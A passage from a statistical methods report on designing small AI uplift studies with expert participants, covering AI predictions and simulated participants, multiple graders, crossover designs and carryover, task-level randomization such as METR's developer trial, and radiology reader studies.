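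### AI predictions and simulated participants

An AI model could instead predict each participant's score from what is known about them. Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods for combining such predictions with real measurements. In its basic form, the analyst averages the predictions for everyone, measures the real outcome for some people, and subtracts the average prediction error in that group. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor.

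Poor predictions can still make the estimate less precise. If predictions vary as much as real scores do, the basic method multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between predictions and scores. This helps only when r exceeds 0.5. At r = 0.2 the variance rises by 60%, whereas ordinary adjustment for the same predictions would reduce it by 4%. Arbour and colleagues therefore recommend treating an AI prediction as one more baseline measure. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025) warn in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* that doing this naively can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. The risk is clearest when the AI model sees some of the trial's results as examples, so researchers running a small study should generate the predictions before they have any results.

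The main uncertainty is how well AI models predict individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) reports 19 studies of digital twins, which are AI models that answer as a particular person would. Each twin was given its human's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twins and humans was 0.20, which would reduce the number of experts needed in a 40-person study by fewer than two. Answering the earlier questions took each person 145 minutes on average, and an expert could spend that time on a baseline task instead.

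Other studies had better results. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 20% fewer participants were needed in samples of 75. In one setting, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found a gain comparable to adding nearly 50% more participants, although it deliberately used cases where an AI model might have relevant knowledge. None of these tests involved experts working with AI.

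A more radical idea is to replace real participants with simulated ones. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer of their twins was about as accurate as that of ten humans. The comparison is misleading for a team that can recruit only ten experts, because the error of a human sample shrinks as more people join, while the twins were off by about 0.35 SD on average however many of them answered. A thousand twins would give a 95% interval of roughly ±0.06 SD around an answer that could easily be wrong by several times as much.

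AI predictions can be less accurate for treatment effects than for averages. Arbour and colleagues reanalysed two experiments on default options, each with 600 people, using AI to predict how each person would have behaved in the other arm. In one experiment, the real data showed a rise of 25 percentage points, while the version with simulated counterparts showed a fall of 20. In the other, the real data showed a rise of 4 points and the simulated version showed a fall of 28.

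Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* why a correct average from the twins is not enough to reduce the number of participants needed. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people they represent would leave the average unchanged but remove all their information about individuals. Newer models and richer personal data did not reliably solve this problem.

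In an uplift study, an AI model playing an unaided virologist would still have its own knowledge of virology. A simulation would also have to predict how real people will use a new AI system, without data on their habits, when this is what the researchers are trying to find out. In the Active Site trial, for example, 40% of people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. De Bartolomeis and colleagues describe a growing consensus that simulated experiments belong in the exploratory stages of research, such as pilot studies.

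### Several graders for each piece of work

If two graders give the same protocol 50 and 70 points, part of the spread between experts is really disagreement between graders. Reliability, R, is the share of the variance in one grader's scores that reflects real differences in the work. Averaging k graders leaves the real differences intact and divides the variance of the grading errors by k, so the reliability of the average is

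R(k) = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The number of experts needed falls in proportion as reliability rises:

| Graders per protocol | Reliability if one grader has 0.5 | Experts needed | Reliability if one grader has 0.8 | Experts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.80 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 30 | 0.89 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 27 | 0.92 | 35 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 24 | 0.95 | 34 |

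When graders disagree a lot, adding a second grader can reduce the number of experts needed by ten, but each further grader helps less. Better grading also makes a baseline test more useful. If the test and the final task each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores cannot correlate above 0.5, however stable people's skills are.

The formula holds only if graders make independent errors. If they all favor polished writing, and AI makes writing more polished, averaging their scores will not remove the bias. Each grader should also score work from both arms, because otherwise one grader's strictness could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Adding graders may use up scarce experts, but grading a protocol usually takes far less time than writing one. Some outcomes don't require judgement. For example, Active Site used instruments to count cells and sequence DNA.

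### The Los Alamos pilot and the choice of outcomes

Romero-Severson and colleagues question whether small uplift studies should aim for statistical precision in the first place. Their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten employees with no laboratory experience, five with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five with only the internet. Over three days, they tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. They could try twice, and an expert gave brief help to anyone who was stuck. The apparent benefit of AI depends on the outcome:

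| Outcome | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the work on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed the work within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

One could accurately report either that AI tripled the success rate or that it helped one extra person. Even the largest difference is weak evidence, because if AI had no effect, chance in the random assignment would still produce a difference at least that large in the ChatGPT group's favor 26% of the time.

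Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use AI and what mistakes they make, ideally with several observers working independently. During preparations, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This suggested a possible safeguard in which AI models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

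They are right that observation can reveal things a success rate hides. A single case is enough to show that a problem exists, and ten people can provide several such cases. But learning whether AI helps on balance requires a comparison, and variation between people is a reason to use statistics, because without them nobody can distinguish a benefit from chance. They also argue that uplift studies do not currently inform yes-or-no decisions, but Anthropic's numerical benchmarks for its virology trials suggest otherwise, at least for some developers.

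Detailed records also create more opportunities to pick a flattering result, as OpenAI's 50 tests did. Outcomes from the same people are usually correlated, which lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. Choosing which participants to analyze creates the same risk. In the Active Site trial, the benefit for cell culture was not quite significant among all 153 people (p = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 who attended enough sessions (p = 0.025).

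Active Site's trial shows how a team can limit this danger and still adjust its plans as it learns. Active Site registered its main outcome before the trial and its detailed analysis plan before anyone could see which results came from which arm. While still blinded, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because the materials it had supplied made that target unrealistic. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to rare successes. Since the analysts did not know who had used AI, they could not have chosen either change to favor one arm. A team with a few dozen experts could do the same with a graded score by registering the score's weights and the baseline measure in advance and labelling any later analysis as exploratory.

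## What is gained when each expert works both with and without AI?

A baseline test accounts for part of the difference in skill between experts. A crossover design goes further by comparing each expert's work with and without AI. Everyone completes two sessions. A randomly chosen half of the experts use AI only in the first session, and the other half use it only in the second. The analyst subtracts each expert's score without AI from their score with AI, averages these differences within each group, and then averages the two results to estimate the uplift.

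### How many experts a crossover saves

A strong virologist tends to score well in both sessions, so much of that person's skill cancels in the subtraction. How much cancels depends on ρ, the correlation between one person's two scores. If scores have the same SD, σ, in both sessions, the difference between a person's two scores has a variance of σ² + σ² − 2ρσ². Averaging over N experts gives

variance in a crossover = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

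For a parallel-group trial with N/2 experts in each arm, squaring the standard error gives

variance with parallel groups = 4σ²/N

For the same precision, a crossover therefore needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many experts as a design in which each expert works in only one condition. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) derives the same ratio. Even if ρ is zero, a crossover needs only half as many experts, because each provides two scores. With ρ = 0.6, twelve experts give the same precision as sixty. They also complete 24 sessions in total instead of 60, which lowers costs when experts charge by the hour.

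| Correlation ρ | Experts in a crossover who match 60 in parallel groups | Minimum detectable effect with 12 experts (exact) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 1.27 SD |
| 0.3 | 21 | 1.06 SD |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.90 SD |
| 0.6 | 12 | 0.80 SD |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.57 SD |

Twelve experts in two parallel groups would have a minimum detectable effect of 1.80 SD.

Like the formula for parallel groups, this one somewhat understates the number of experts needed when the sample is small. With 12 experts, the t-test has 10 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the spread, and its significance threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.23 standard errors. Matching 60 people then takes about 14 experts instead of 12. With six experts the correction is large, raising the multiplier in the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 to about 3.8.

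AI also helps some people more than others. A team that estimates ρ from two sessions without AI will miss this variation. If individual uplift has an SD of ω, the variance of the crossover estimate rises by ω²/N. Suppose ω is half of σ and unrelated to skill. Twelve experts then give the precision of about 51, not 60. Senn and Hildebrand pointed out in *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual* that statisticians had paid little attention to this kind of variation. A team needs several tasks per person, rather than one session per condition, to distinguish an expert who gained little from AI from one who had a bad day.

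Dropout is a bigger problem in a crossover than in a one-session trial, because an expert who leaves halfway provides no comparison between their own work with and without AI. If only a third of the experts returned for the second session, as in the Amazon study, a crossover that began with 12 experts would end with four. The order of the sessions may also affect who leaves, since someone who has just used AI may be reluctant to return and do similar work without it.

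### Practice cancels, but carryover does not

Experts may do better in their second session because they know the format, or worse because they are tired. Let b be the average score without AI in the first session, u the uplift, and p the effect of practice or fatigue. Let c be the carryover, which is how much using AI in the first session raises a person's later score without AI, beyond the effect of ordinary practice.

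| Order | First session | Second session | Score with AI minus score without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI first | b + u | b + p + c | u − p − c |
| AI second | b | b + p + u | u + p |

The average of the two differences is u − c/2. Practice cancels because it lowers one difference and raises the other by the same amount. Carryover lowers only one difference, so half of it remains in the average. Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, gives the same result for drug trials. If the agency's AI model adds 8 points, practice adds 5 and carryover adds 4, then virologists who start with AI appear to lose 1 point from it, the others appear to gain 13, and the estimated uplift is 6.

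The analyst has to average the differences within each order first, then average the two results. With nine people in one order and six in the other, averaging all 15 differences together would leave a fifth of the practice effect in the estimate.

Carryover can be positive or negative. If experts learn a useful technique from the AI model, they will do better when they later work without the model, so carryover is positive and the study underestimates uplift. If they rely on the model and learn less, or put in less effort once it is gone, carryover is negative and the study overestimates uplift. Shi and Ye show that positive carryover reduces power but does not raise the false-positive rate of a one-sided test for a benefit, while negative carryover can raise it. Underestimating a benefit is the safer mistake in most drug trials, but not in a test for dangerous capabilities.

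Carryover from using AI in the first session probably won't improve later unaided work by more than AI improved the assisted work. If the carryover c is between zero and the true uplift u, the estimate will on average be between u/2 and u. A cautious agency could therefore double the upper end of its confidence interval.

Carryover does less harm when the question is only whether there is any uplift. According to a result Koner cites, a crossover has more power than a parallel-group trial with the same number of people as long as c/u is below 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.6, this limit is 1.1, so the crossover would still have more power if the entire benefit of AI carried over (c/u = 1).

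### Why a rest period helps less than in medicine

Drug trials deal with carryover through a washout period, a gap between treatments that lasts until the drug has left the body. But an expert who has learned from an AI model why a protocol fails will still know it three weeks later. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) makes the same point about software engineering, where a washout would often require people to unlearn a technique or tool.

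Medical trials have the same problem when a treatment changes habits. Shi and Ye discuss an HIV-prevention trial in which young women used a monthly vaginal ring and daily pills, one after the other, in random order. The ring takes no effort once in place, and women who got used to it might have found daily pills harder to keep up. A washout period would not remove that habit, and leaving the participants unprotected during it would have been unethical.

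An experiment with students suggests that carryover from AI can last through a week's break. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 computer engineering students look for flaws, such as vague or contradictory wording, in the specifications of two video games. The students used ChatGPT in one session and worked without it in the other. Their accuracy was about 8 points out of 100 lower with ChatGPT, although the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Students who began without ChatGPT improved by about 12 points between sessions, while those who began with it improved by 6 or 7. Broccia and colleagues conclude that learning the task with ChatGPT may slow skill development.

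This would be negative carryover, but the design cannot establish it. Two orders and two sessions give four averages. Koner explains that after the analyst estimates the session and treatment effects, only one comparison remains, and it could reflect either carryover or a treatment effect that changed between sessions. A difference in skill between the two groups of 17 students could also produce it.

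A long gap between sessions gives experts time to look things up, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that participants without AI may turn to commercial tools "after hours". The developer may also update the model between sessions, so that the two halves of the group use different systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. A few days is long enough for people to recover from fatigue, and there is little reason to make the gap much longer.

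### The test for carryover that statisticians abandoned

In 1965, Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure that tests for carryover and uses the result to choose the analysis. The analyst first adds up each person's two scores and compares these totals between the two orders. Everyone has had both treatments, so a difference in totals suggests carryover. If the difference is significant at the 10% level, the analyst discards the second session and compares the groups on the first session alone. Otherwise, the analyst uses the data from both sessions.

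Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that this procedure produces too many false positives. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, illustrates the problem with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, in which the treatments were equally good and there was no carryover:

| Analysis at the 5% level | False positives in 1,000 trials |
| --- | --- |
| Full crossover | 50 |
| First session only | 53 |
| Two-stage procedure | 91 |

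The carryover test gave a false positive in 99 of the trials, and in 48 of those the first-session comparison was also significant. This happens because chance sometimes puts the stronger people in one group. Their higher totals then look like carryover, and their higher first-session scores look like a treatment effect. This imbalance doesn't affect the full crossover, which compares people with themselves, but the two-stage procedure discards that comparison in exactly these cases. Senn noted in *Viewpoint* (2022) that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

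Senn advises researchers never to use the two-stage procedure, and to run a crossover only when knowledge of the subject gives them good reason to think carryover is small. In *Is the ‘simple carry‐over’ model useful?*, he argues that statistical models are not a satisfactory substitute when researchers cannot defend the assumption of no important carryover.

Frattini and colleagues examined 67 crossover experiments in software engineering, with a median of 21 participants. All came from papers that cited guidelines on including carryover in the statistical model, but only about 3% of the experiments included it. Researchers need to explain why carryover should be small for their particular tasks, and many of these papers did not mention the problem. By Senn's argument, that omission is more serious than the missing term, because a design with two orders and two sessions would estimate the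 term poorly anyway.

### Designing the tasks so that little carries over

The most useful precaution is to give experts a different task in each session. A virologist who diagnoses the same failed protocol twice can reuse the first answer, but if the sessions use two protocols that fail for unrelated reasons, only general lessons carry over. A team can reduce this remaining carryover by letting everyone practise with the AI model before the study, so that they have already learned how to prompt it and what it is good at.

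Different tasks have a price, because scores on them correlate less than scores on the same task done twice. If ρ falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the crossover needs 21 experts instead of 12. The tasks also have to be about equally difficult, or the design has to balance the difference. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) describes a study in which 20 students learned how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. The researchers counterbalanced the assignment, meaning that they spread the combinations of tool and topic evenly. Applied to two virology tasks, X and Y, full counterbalancing takes four groups:

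| Group | First session | Second session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | X with AI | Y without AI |
| 2 | Y with AI | X without AI |
| 3 | X without AI | Y with AI |
| 4 | Y without AI | X with AI |

With twelve experts, each group would have three people. A simpler option is for everyone to do X first and Y second, as in the experiment by Broccia and colleagues, where all the students inspected the same game first. Any difference in difficulty between X and Y then cancels from the estimated uplift, as practice does, but it remains in the learning gains, so some of the students' improvement may have come from an easier second document.

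With three conditions, such as the internet, an older model and a new model, the team can use a Latin square, in which each condition appears equally often in each position. The three orders ABC, BCA and CAB satisfy this, but B always comes directly after A and never directly after C. If the team uses all six possible orders, each condition directly follows every other condition equally often, and 12 experts would fill each order twice. Four conditions need only four well-chosen orders to achieve the same balance. However, each added condition requires another session, which gives people another chance to drop out.

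Longer designs also let the analyst estimate carryover from differences within people. In simulations in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease*, including a carryover term in the analysis removed the bias from carryover but reduced power when there was no carryover. The simulated carryover took the form that the analysis assumed, but real carryover may not. The usual model assumes that a condition has the same carryover effect whichever condition follows it. This seems unlikely in an uplift study, because what an expert learns from AI helps more in a later session without AI than in one where the expert can ask the AI again.

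The first session on its own is a parallel-group trial that carryover cannot affect, so a team should report its result alongside the full crossover result. The team must not choose between the two after seeing the data, because that would repeat the two-stage procedure. Comparing the two estimates is also a weak check for carryover. With 12 experts and ρ = 0.6, the first-session estimate has a standard error of 0.58 SD, compared with 0.26 SD for the crossover, so the comparison would reliably detect only carryover of almost 3 SD or more.

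### Two crossovers with professionals

In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) recruited four physicians and a pharmacist at Japan's national reference centre for emerging infections. Each extracted data from four papers on mpox, some with a summary written by OpenAI's o3 model and some without. Unaided extractions took about 35 minutes, and the nine of the 20 done with AI took 7.9 minutes less on average (95% interval from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster).

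Carryover was probably small here, because a summary of one paper helps little with the next and the participants could not ask the AI questions. The trial was too small to detect the 10-minute difference that Ishikane and colleagues had planned for, since the interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 13 minutes. Their statistical model also had no term for practice, which matters when the two conditions are not evenly balanced. Because every extraction was correct in both conditions, the trial could not show whether AI affects quality on harder material.

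An AI tool called Easy-ICD suggests diagnosis codes for hospital notes. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested it with professional coders in Norway and Sweden. They invited over 100 coders, enrolled 17 and analysed 15. Each coder worked on ten long notes in the first session and ten short notes in the second. Nine had the tool only for the short notes, and six only for the long ones.

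| Median seconds per note | Long notes, first session | Short notes, second session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine coders, tool second | 270 without tool | 119 with tool |
| Six coders, tool first | 121.5 with tool | 101.5 without tool |

Chomutare and colleagues analysed each session separately because the notes differed in length. They concluded that the tool saves time on long notes, where the difference was highly significant, but not on short ones. Analysing the sessions separately loses the main benefit of a crossover, as they acknowledge, and compares six coders with nine others. The six were faster in both sessions, including the session in which only the nine had the tool. The notes were in Swedish, and five of the six were Swedish, compared with three of the nine. The medians would be roughly the same if the tool saved 65 seconds on every note, long or short, and the six were 83 seconds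 faster to begin with.

The separate analysis also treated 150 notes per session as independent, although they came from 15 people, so its intervals are too narrow. Comparing each person's results with and without the tool would have removed the difference in speed between the groups. It would also have drawn attention to accuracy, which was higher with the tool by 8 points in one order and 7 in the other. The team could have included both short and long notes in each session to learn whether the tool helps more with long ones.

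### Fixed order and staggered access

Some teams have everyone work without AI first and with AI second, so that AI can't influence the unaided work. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* used this order with five physicians for that reason. But in the notation of the table above, a fixed order estimates u + p, so all of the practice effect counts as uplift. If practice adds 12 points to students' scores and ChatGPT lowers them by 8, as in the figures from Broccia and colleagues, a study with only this order would make ChatGPT appear to raise scores by about 4 points.

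The result can still be useful as an upper limit. If experts do hardly any better in the second session, even with the benefit of practice, the AI model probably adds little, unless they were tired or had lost interest. Reversing the order gives u − p − c, which is too low if practice and carryover are positive. *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* describes a study that put AI first for this reason. When an order is fixed, its likely bias should run against the conclusion the team wants to draw.

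A better way to keep AI from influencing unaided work is to randomize when each expert gets access. Everyone works without AI in the first session, a random half get it in the second, and everyone has it in the third. The analyst compares the two groups in the second session, when both have had the same practice, and nobody has to work without AI after using it. This is a small version of what medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. A team can also stop after two sessions, which makes the study a parallel-group trial with the full first session as its baseline test.

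These designs avoid carryover into unaided work but need many more people than a crossover. With ρ = 0.6 and the same uplift in every session, the numbers for equal precision are:

| Design | Experts | Sessions in total | Bias from the order of sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel groups, one session | 60 | 60 | None |
| One session without AI, then AI for a random half | 38 | 76 | None |
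| Staggered access over three sessions | 33 | 99 | None |
| Crossover | 12 | 24 | Half of the carryover |
| Fixed order, no AI then AI | 12 | 24 | All of the practice effect |

The third session reduces the number of experts needed by only about five. Its main advantage may be easier recruitment, because it guarantees every expert a turn with the AI model.

### When to use a crossover

A crossover suits work that experts do repeatedly on separate cases, such as extracting data from papers, coding hospital notes or reviewing unrelated pieces of software. The AI model's help should be specific to each case, and participants should already know how to use the model. The sessions must be short enough that nearly everyone will complete both. Under these conditions, splitting 12 to 20 experts into parallel groups would usually waste most of the evidence they could provide.

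The design also suits comparisons of two AI models, because only the difference between their carryover effects biases the result. If experts learn about the same amount from each model, the bias largely disappears. If the 22 people in the comparison of Claude Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 had used both models, and their scores with the two had correlated at 0.5, the minimum detectable effect would have been about 0.6 SD instead of 1.2 SD. But Anthropic would have needed a second virology procedure of similar difficulty and 16 more hours from each biologist.

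A crossover is a poor choice when the AI model can teach a general method that solves both tasks, or when only one task matters and an expert can solve it only once. It is also a poor choice if many experts are likely to leave after the first session or refuse to work without AI. A developer that wants to show that uplift is small has a further reason to avoid it when carryover is likely to be positive, because the bias would favor the developer's conclusion. If the developer can find about 40 experts, it should have everyone complete one session without AI and then give AI to a random half. With only a dozen, it can still run the crossover if it states in advance how much carryover it considers possible and widens the interval to match.

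## Can more tasks make up for fewer experts?

More tasks can partly make up for fewer experts. A crossover usually takes two sessions from each expert, but experts whose work comes in small pieces, such as fixing bugs or reading X-rays, can contribute dozens of results. In task-level randomization, a coin flip decides for each task whether the expert may use AI. Each expert then works in both conditions many times in a mixed order, so practice and fatigue affect both about equally. Extra tasks make the estimate of AI's effect on the experts in the study more precise, but they don't show how much that effect varies among experts outside it.

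### METR's trial with 16 developers

The best-known example is METR's trial of AI coding tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Of 51 developers who filled out an interest survey, about 20 qualified, and several of those dropped out. METR paid $150 an hour, and the tasks took two hours on average, so the work itself cost about $74,000.

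Each developer first listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers worked in any order, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long they had spent. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not affect the result by, for example, leading them to split one task into three.

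The analysis is a regression on the logarithm of completion time:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use it and 0 if not, and e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time. The forecast works like the baseline test for virologists, except that it measures the task's difficulty more than the person's skill. Forecasts and actual times had a correlation of 0.59 for tasks without AI, so by the usual formula, adjusting for the forecasts removes about a third of the variance. The adjustment also corrected for a chance imbalance between the two groups of tasks. Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. After adjustment, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had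 expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The 19% figure is out of date, because the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models. METR described its own follow-up in February 2026 as "very weak evidence", according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). The trial's design is still worth copying, because giving each of the 16 developers many tasks let it detect much smaller effects. The interval implies that completion times typically differed from the regression's predictions by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. With that much noise, 16 developers doing one task each could have reliably detected AI's effect only if it multiplied or divided completion times by at least about 2.4. With 246 tasks, the trial could reliably detect a 25% increase or a 20% cut.

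Randomizing tasks also creates problems that a trial with one session per person doesn't have. Developers could have saved the tasks without AI for when they had more energy. Another team could prevent this by fixing a random task order in advance. Developers also sometimes worked on several tasks at once, which makes the time for each harder to measure. They failed to finish 13 tasks, seven without AI and six with it, and deliberately dropped another 24. What they learned from AI on one task could also have helped them on the next, though probably not much, because the bugs were unrelated and the developers already knew the code.

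Compliance was imperfect too. Reviewers found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, and no AI use in 16% of those where it was allowed. Becker and colleagues rightly compared tasks by whether AI was allowed, since developers may skip AI on the tasks where it would help least. The result is therefore the effect of allowing AI, which may be somewhat smaller than the effect of using it.

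### The limit set by the number of experts

Suppose p experts each do the same q tasks, and a coin flip determines whether AI is available for each expert-task pair. Uplift varies across experts with SD τP and across tasks with SD τT. Let σ be the noise that remains in a single score after accounting for the expert's skill and the task's difficulty.

Averaging over p people leaves a variance of τP²/p from the differences between them, and averaging over q tasks leaves τT²/q. The noise is spread over pq scores, half of them in each condition, so each condition's average has a noise variance of 2σ²/(pq), and the difference between the two has twice that. Altogether,

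variance of estimated uplift ≈ τP²/p + τT²/q + 4σ²/(pq)

This example sets σ = 1 and assumes, for illustration, that both spreads of uplift are 0.4. With 16 experts and 15 tasks, the three terms are 0.010, 0.011 and 0.017, so the standard error is 0.19 and the minimum detectable effect is 0.54σ. If an expert's scores on two tasks correlate at 0.6, σ is 0.63 of the ordinary SD, and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.34 SD, compared with 1.4 SD for a parallel-group trial with 16 people.

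With unlimited tasks, the last two terms vanish but the first stays at 0.010, so the standard error never falls below 0.10. A smaller group of experts has a higher floor, and replacing experts with tasks quickly becomes expensive:

| Experts | Tasks per expert for a standard error of 0.19 | Sessions in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 9 | 288 |
| 16 | 15 | 240 |
| 12 | 21 | 252 |
| 8 | 39 | 312 |
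| 6 | 78 | 468 |
| 5 | 180 | 900 |
| 4 | Impossible | |

Going from 16 experts to 8 requires about 30% more sessions, which may be worthwhile when experts are hard to find. Going from 8 to 5 nearly triples the number of sessions. The table slightly understates how many sessions the smallest groups need, because it ignores their higher significance threshold.

Adding experts has a similar limit. With 15 shared tasks, even an unlimited number of experts would leave a standard error of 0.10. Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments* (2014) that adding participants in such designs usually raises power only to a ceiling below 100%, which depends on the sample of tasks. Conventional power calculations miss this ceiling because they do not treat tasks as a source of random variation.

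This ceiling may be lower for AI than for other kinds of help, because everyone in a study uses the same model. If the model gives wrong advice about one protocol, it will probably mislead most of the virologists who ask about it, so recruiting more virologists for that protocol would mainly produce more instances of the same mistake.

Ignoring variation in AI's effect across experts and tasks does more harm than the variation itself. Suppose AI helps some experts and hinders others, and its effect also varies in this way across tasks, but the average effect is zero. An analyst who treats the 240 scores as independent would wrongly report an effect nearly one time in five, instead of one in 20. With 50 tasks per expert, the rate would exceed one in four, because the extra data reduce the calculated error much more than the actual error. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with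 More Than One Random Factor*, warn of serious bias from this mistake. They recommend linear mixed models, which estimate the average effect along with the variation between people and between tasks. The analysis of the Easy-ICD trial had a version of this problem.

Whether a term belongs in the formula depends on the claim. If an agency cares only about the 15 tasks in the study, perhaps because they are the 15 known obstacles in a procedure, the formula can omit τT²/q. Likewise, it can omit τP²/p if the conclusion concerns only the people who took part.

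In their main analysis of METR's trial, Becker and colleagues calculate the interval as if tasks were independent. They argue that clustering the standard errors by developer is not necessarily appropriate because METR did not pick developers at random and assigned AI by task. That is defensible for a claim about the 16 developers in the trial. They also report that clustering gives similar results, and that a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws developers and then tasks from the data, gives a somewhat wider interval. But if AI's effect varied between developers by about 20%, an interval meant to cover experienced developers in general would include changes in completion time from roughly −1% to +44%. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI slowed these 16 developers than that it slowed similar developers.

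### When experts bring their own tasks

METR's developers each worked on their own list of tasks, so the study had 246 different tasks, not 15 shared ones. If each of p experts brings m tasks, the formula becomes

variance of estimated uplift ≈ τP²/p + (τT² + 4σ²)/(pm)

The task term almost disappears because it is now divided by the total number of tasks. The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* confirms psychologist Herbert Clark's old point that standard repeated-measures analysis gives correct results when every participant has different materials.

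The drawback is that nobody else does the same task, so the analyst can't tell a hard task from a bad day. Differences in difficulty become part of σ unless something else measures them. With 16 experts doing 15 tasks each, and difficulty varying as much as the remaining noise, the designs compare as follows:

| How tasks are distributed | Different tasks | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone does the same 15 | 15 | 0.19 |
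| Four groups of four experts, each group with its own 15 | 60 | 0.17 |
| Everyone brings 15, no measure of difficulty | 240 | 0.21 |
| Everyone brings 15, forecasts correlate at 0.6 with results | 240 | 0.18 |

Forecasts like METR's are well worth the few minutes they take an expert here. Splitting experts into groups works slightly better, because four people do each task and the analyst can estimate its difficulty directly. But someone then has to write 60 tasks, which may take other experts' time. Tasks that participants bring themselves are also more realistic, but they let participants decide what the study measures. An expert who dislikes working without AI might hold back the tasks where AI helps most.

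Developers also completed very different numbers of tasks. One completed 28 and another only two, and six of the 16 completed more than half of the tasks. For the term τP²/p, this imbalance makes the 16 developers equivalent to about 13.6 who contribute equally. A team can avoid this loss by setting a quota or by averaging the effects within each developer first, though averaging this way gives noisy individual results too much influence.

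When money is the constraint, the best number of tasks per expert depends on what it costs to find and train one. If recruiting an expert costs c times as much as running one task, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

m = √(c × (τT² + 4σ²)/τP²)

With the values used above, and ignoring differences in difficulty, that is 5 tasks when recruitment costs as much as one task, and 16 when it costs as much as ten. If a specialty has only a dozen willing people, the budget matters less and it makes sense to use many more tasks than this.

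Task length is usually what limits how many tasks each expert can do. Anthropic's virology trials gave people 16 hours to write one protocol, so 15 protocols would take each biologist six full working weeks. A question from the Virology Capabilities Test takes an expert 15 to 30 minutes, so 15 of them fit into a day. Short questions therefore give a much more precise estimate, but of a narrower kind of uplift. An AI model could help experts answer isolated questions without helping them put a long procedure together, and the formula doesn't account for this difference.

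A person who makes many judgements may also become inconsistent. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, collected 7,182 ratings of research ideas from 57 researchers and found that ratings of the same idea drifted over time. Randomly assigning tasks to conditions spreads this drift over both conditions, so the drift adds noise but little bias.

### Reader studies in radiology

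Radiologists have used this approach for decades. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, a few readers each judge many images with and without an aid, such as software that marks suspicious areas. In the fully crossed version, every reader judges every case in both conditions, usually in two sessions at least four weeks apart. Readers have the aid for half of the cases in the first session and for the other half in the second.

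The usual outcome is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen diseased case more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. A reader who guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader has 1. Since an AUC belongs to a whole set of readings, analysts cannot simply average scores per case. Two methods are standard:

- Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz (1992) leave out one case at a time and recalculate each reader's AUC. The changes show how much each case contributes, and an analysis of variance then treats both readers and cases as random samples.
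- Obuchowski and Rockette (1995) analyse the readers' AUCs directly and correct for the correlations that arise because everyone read the same cases.

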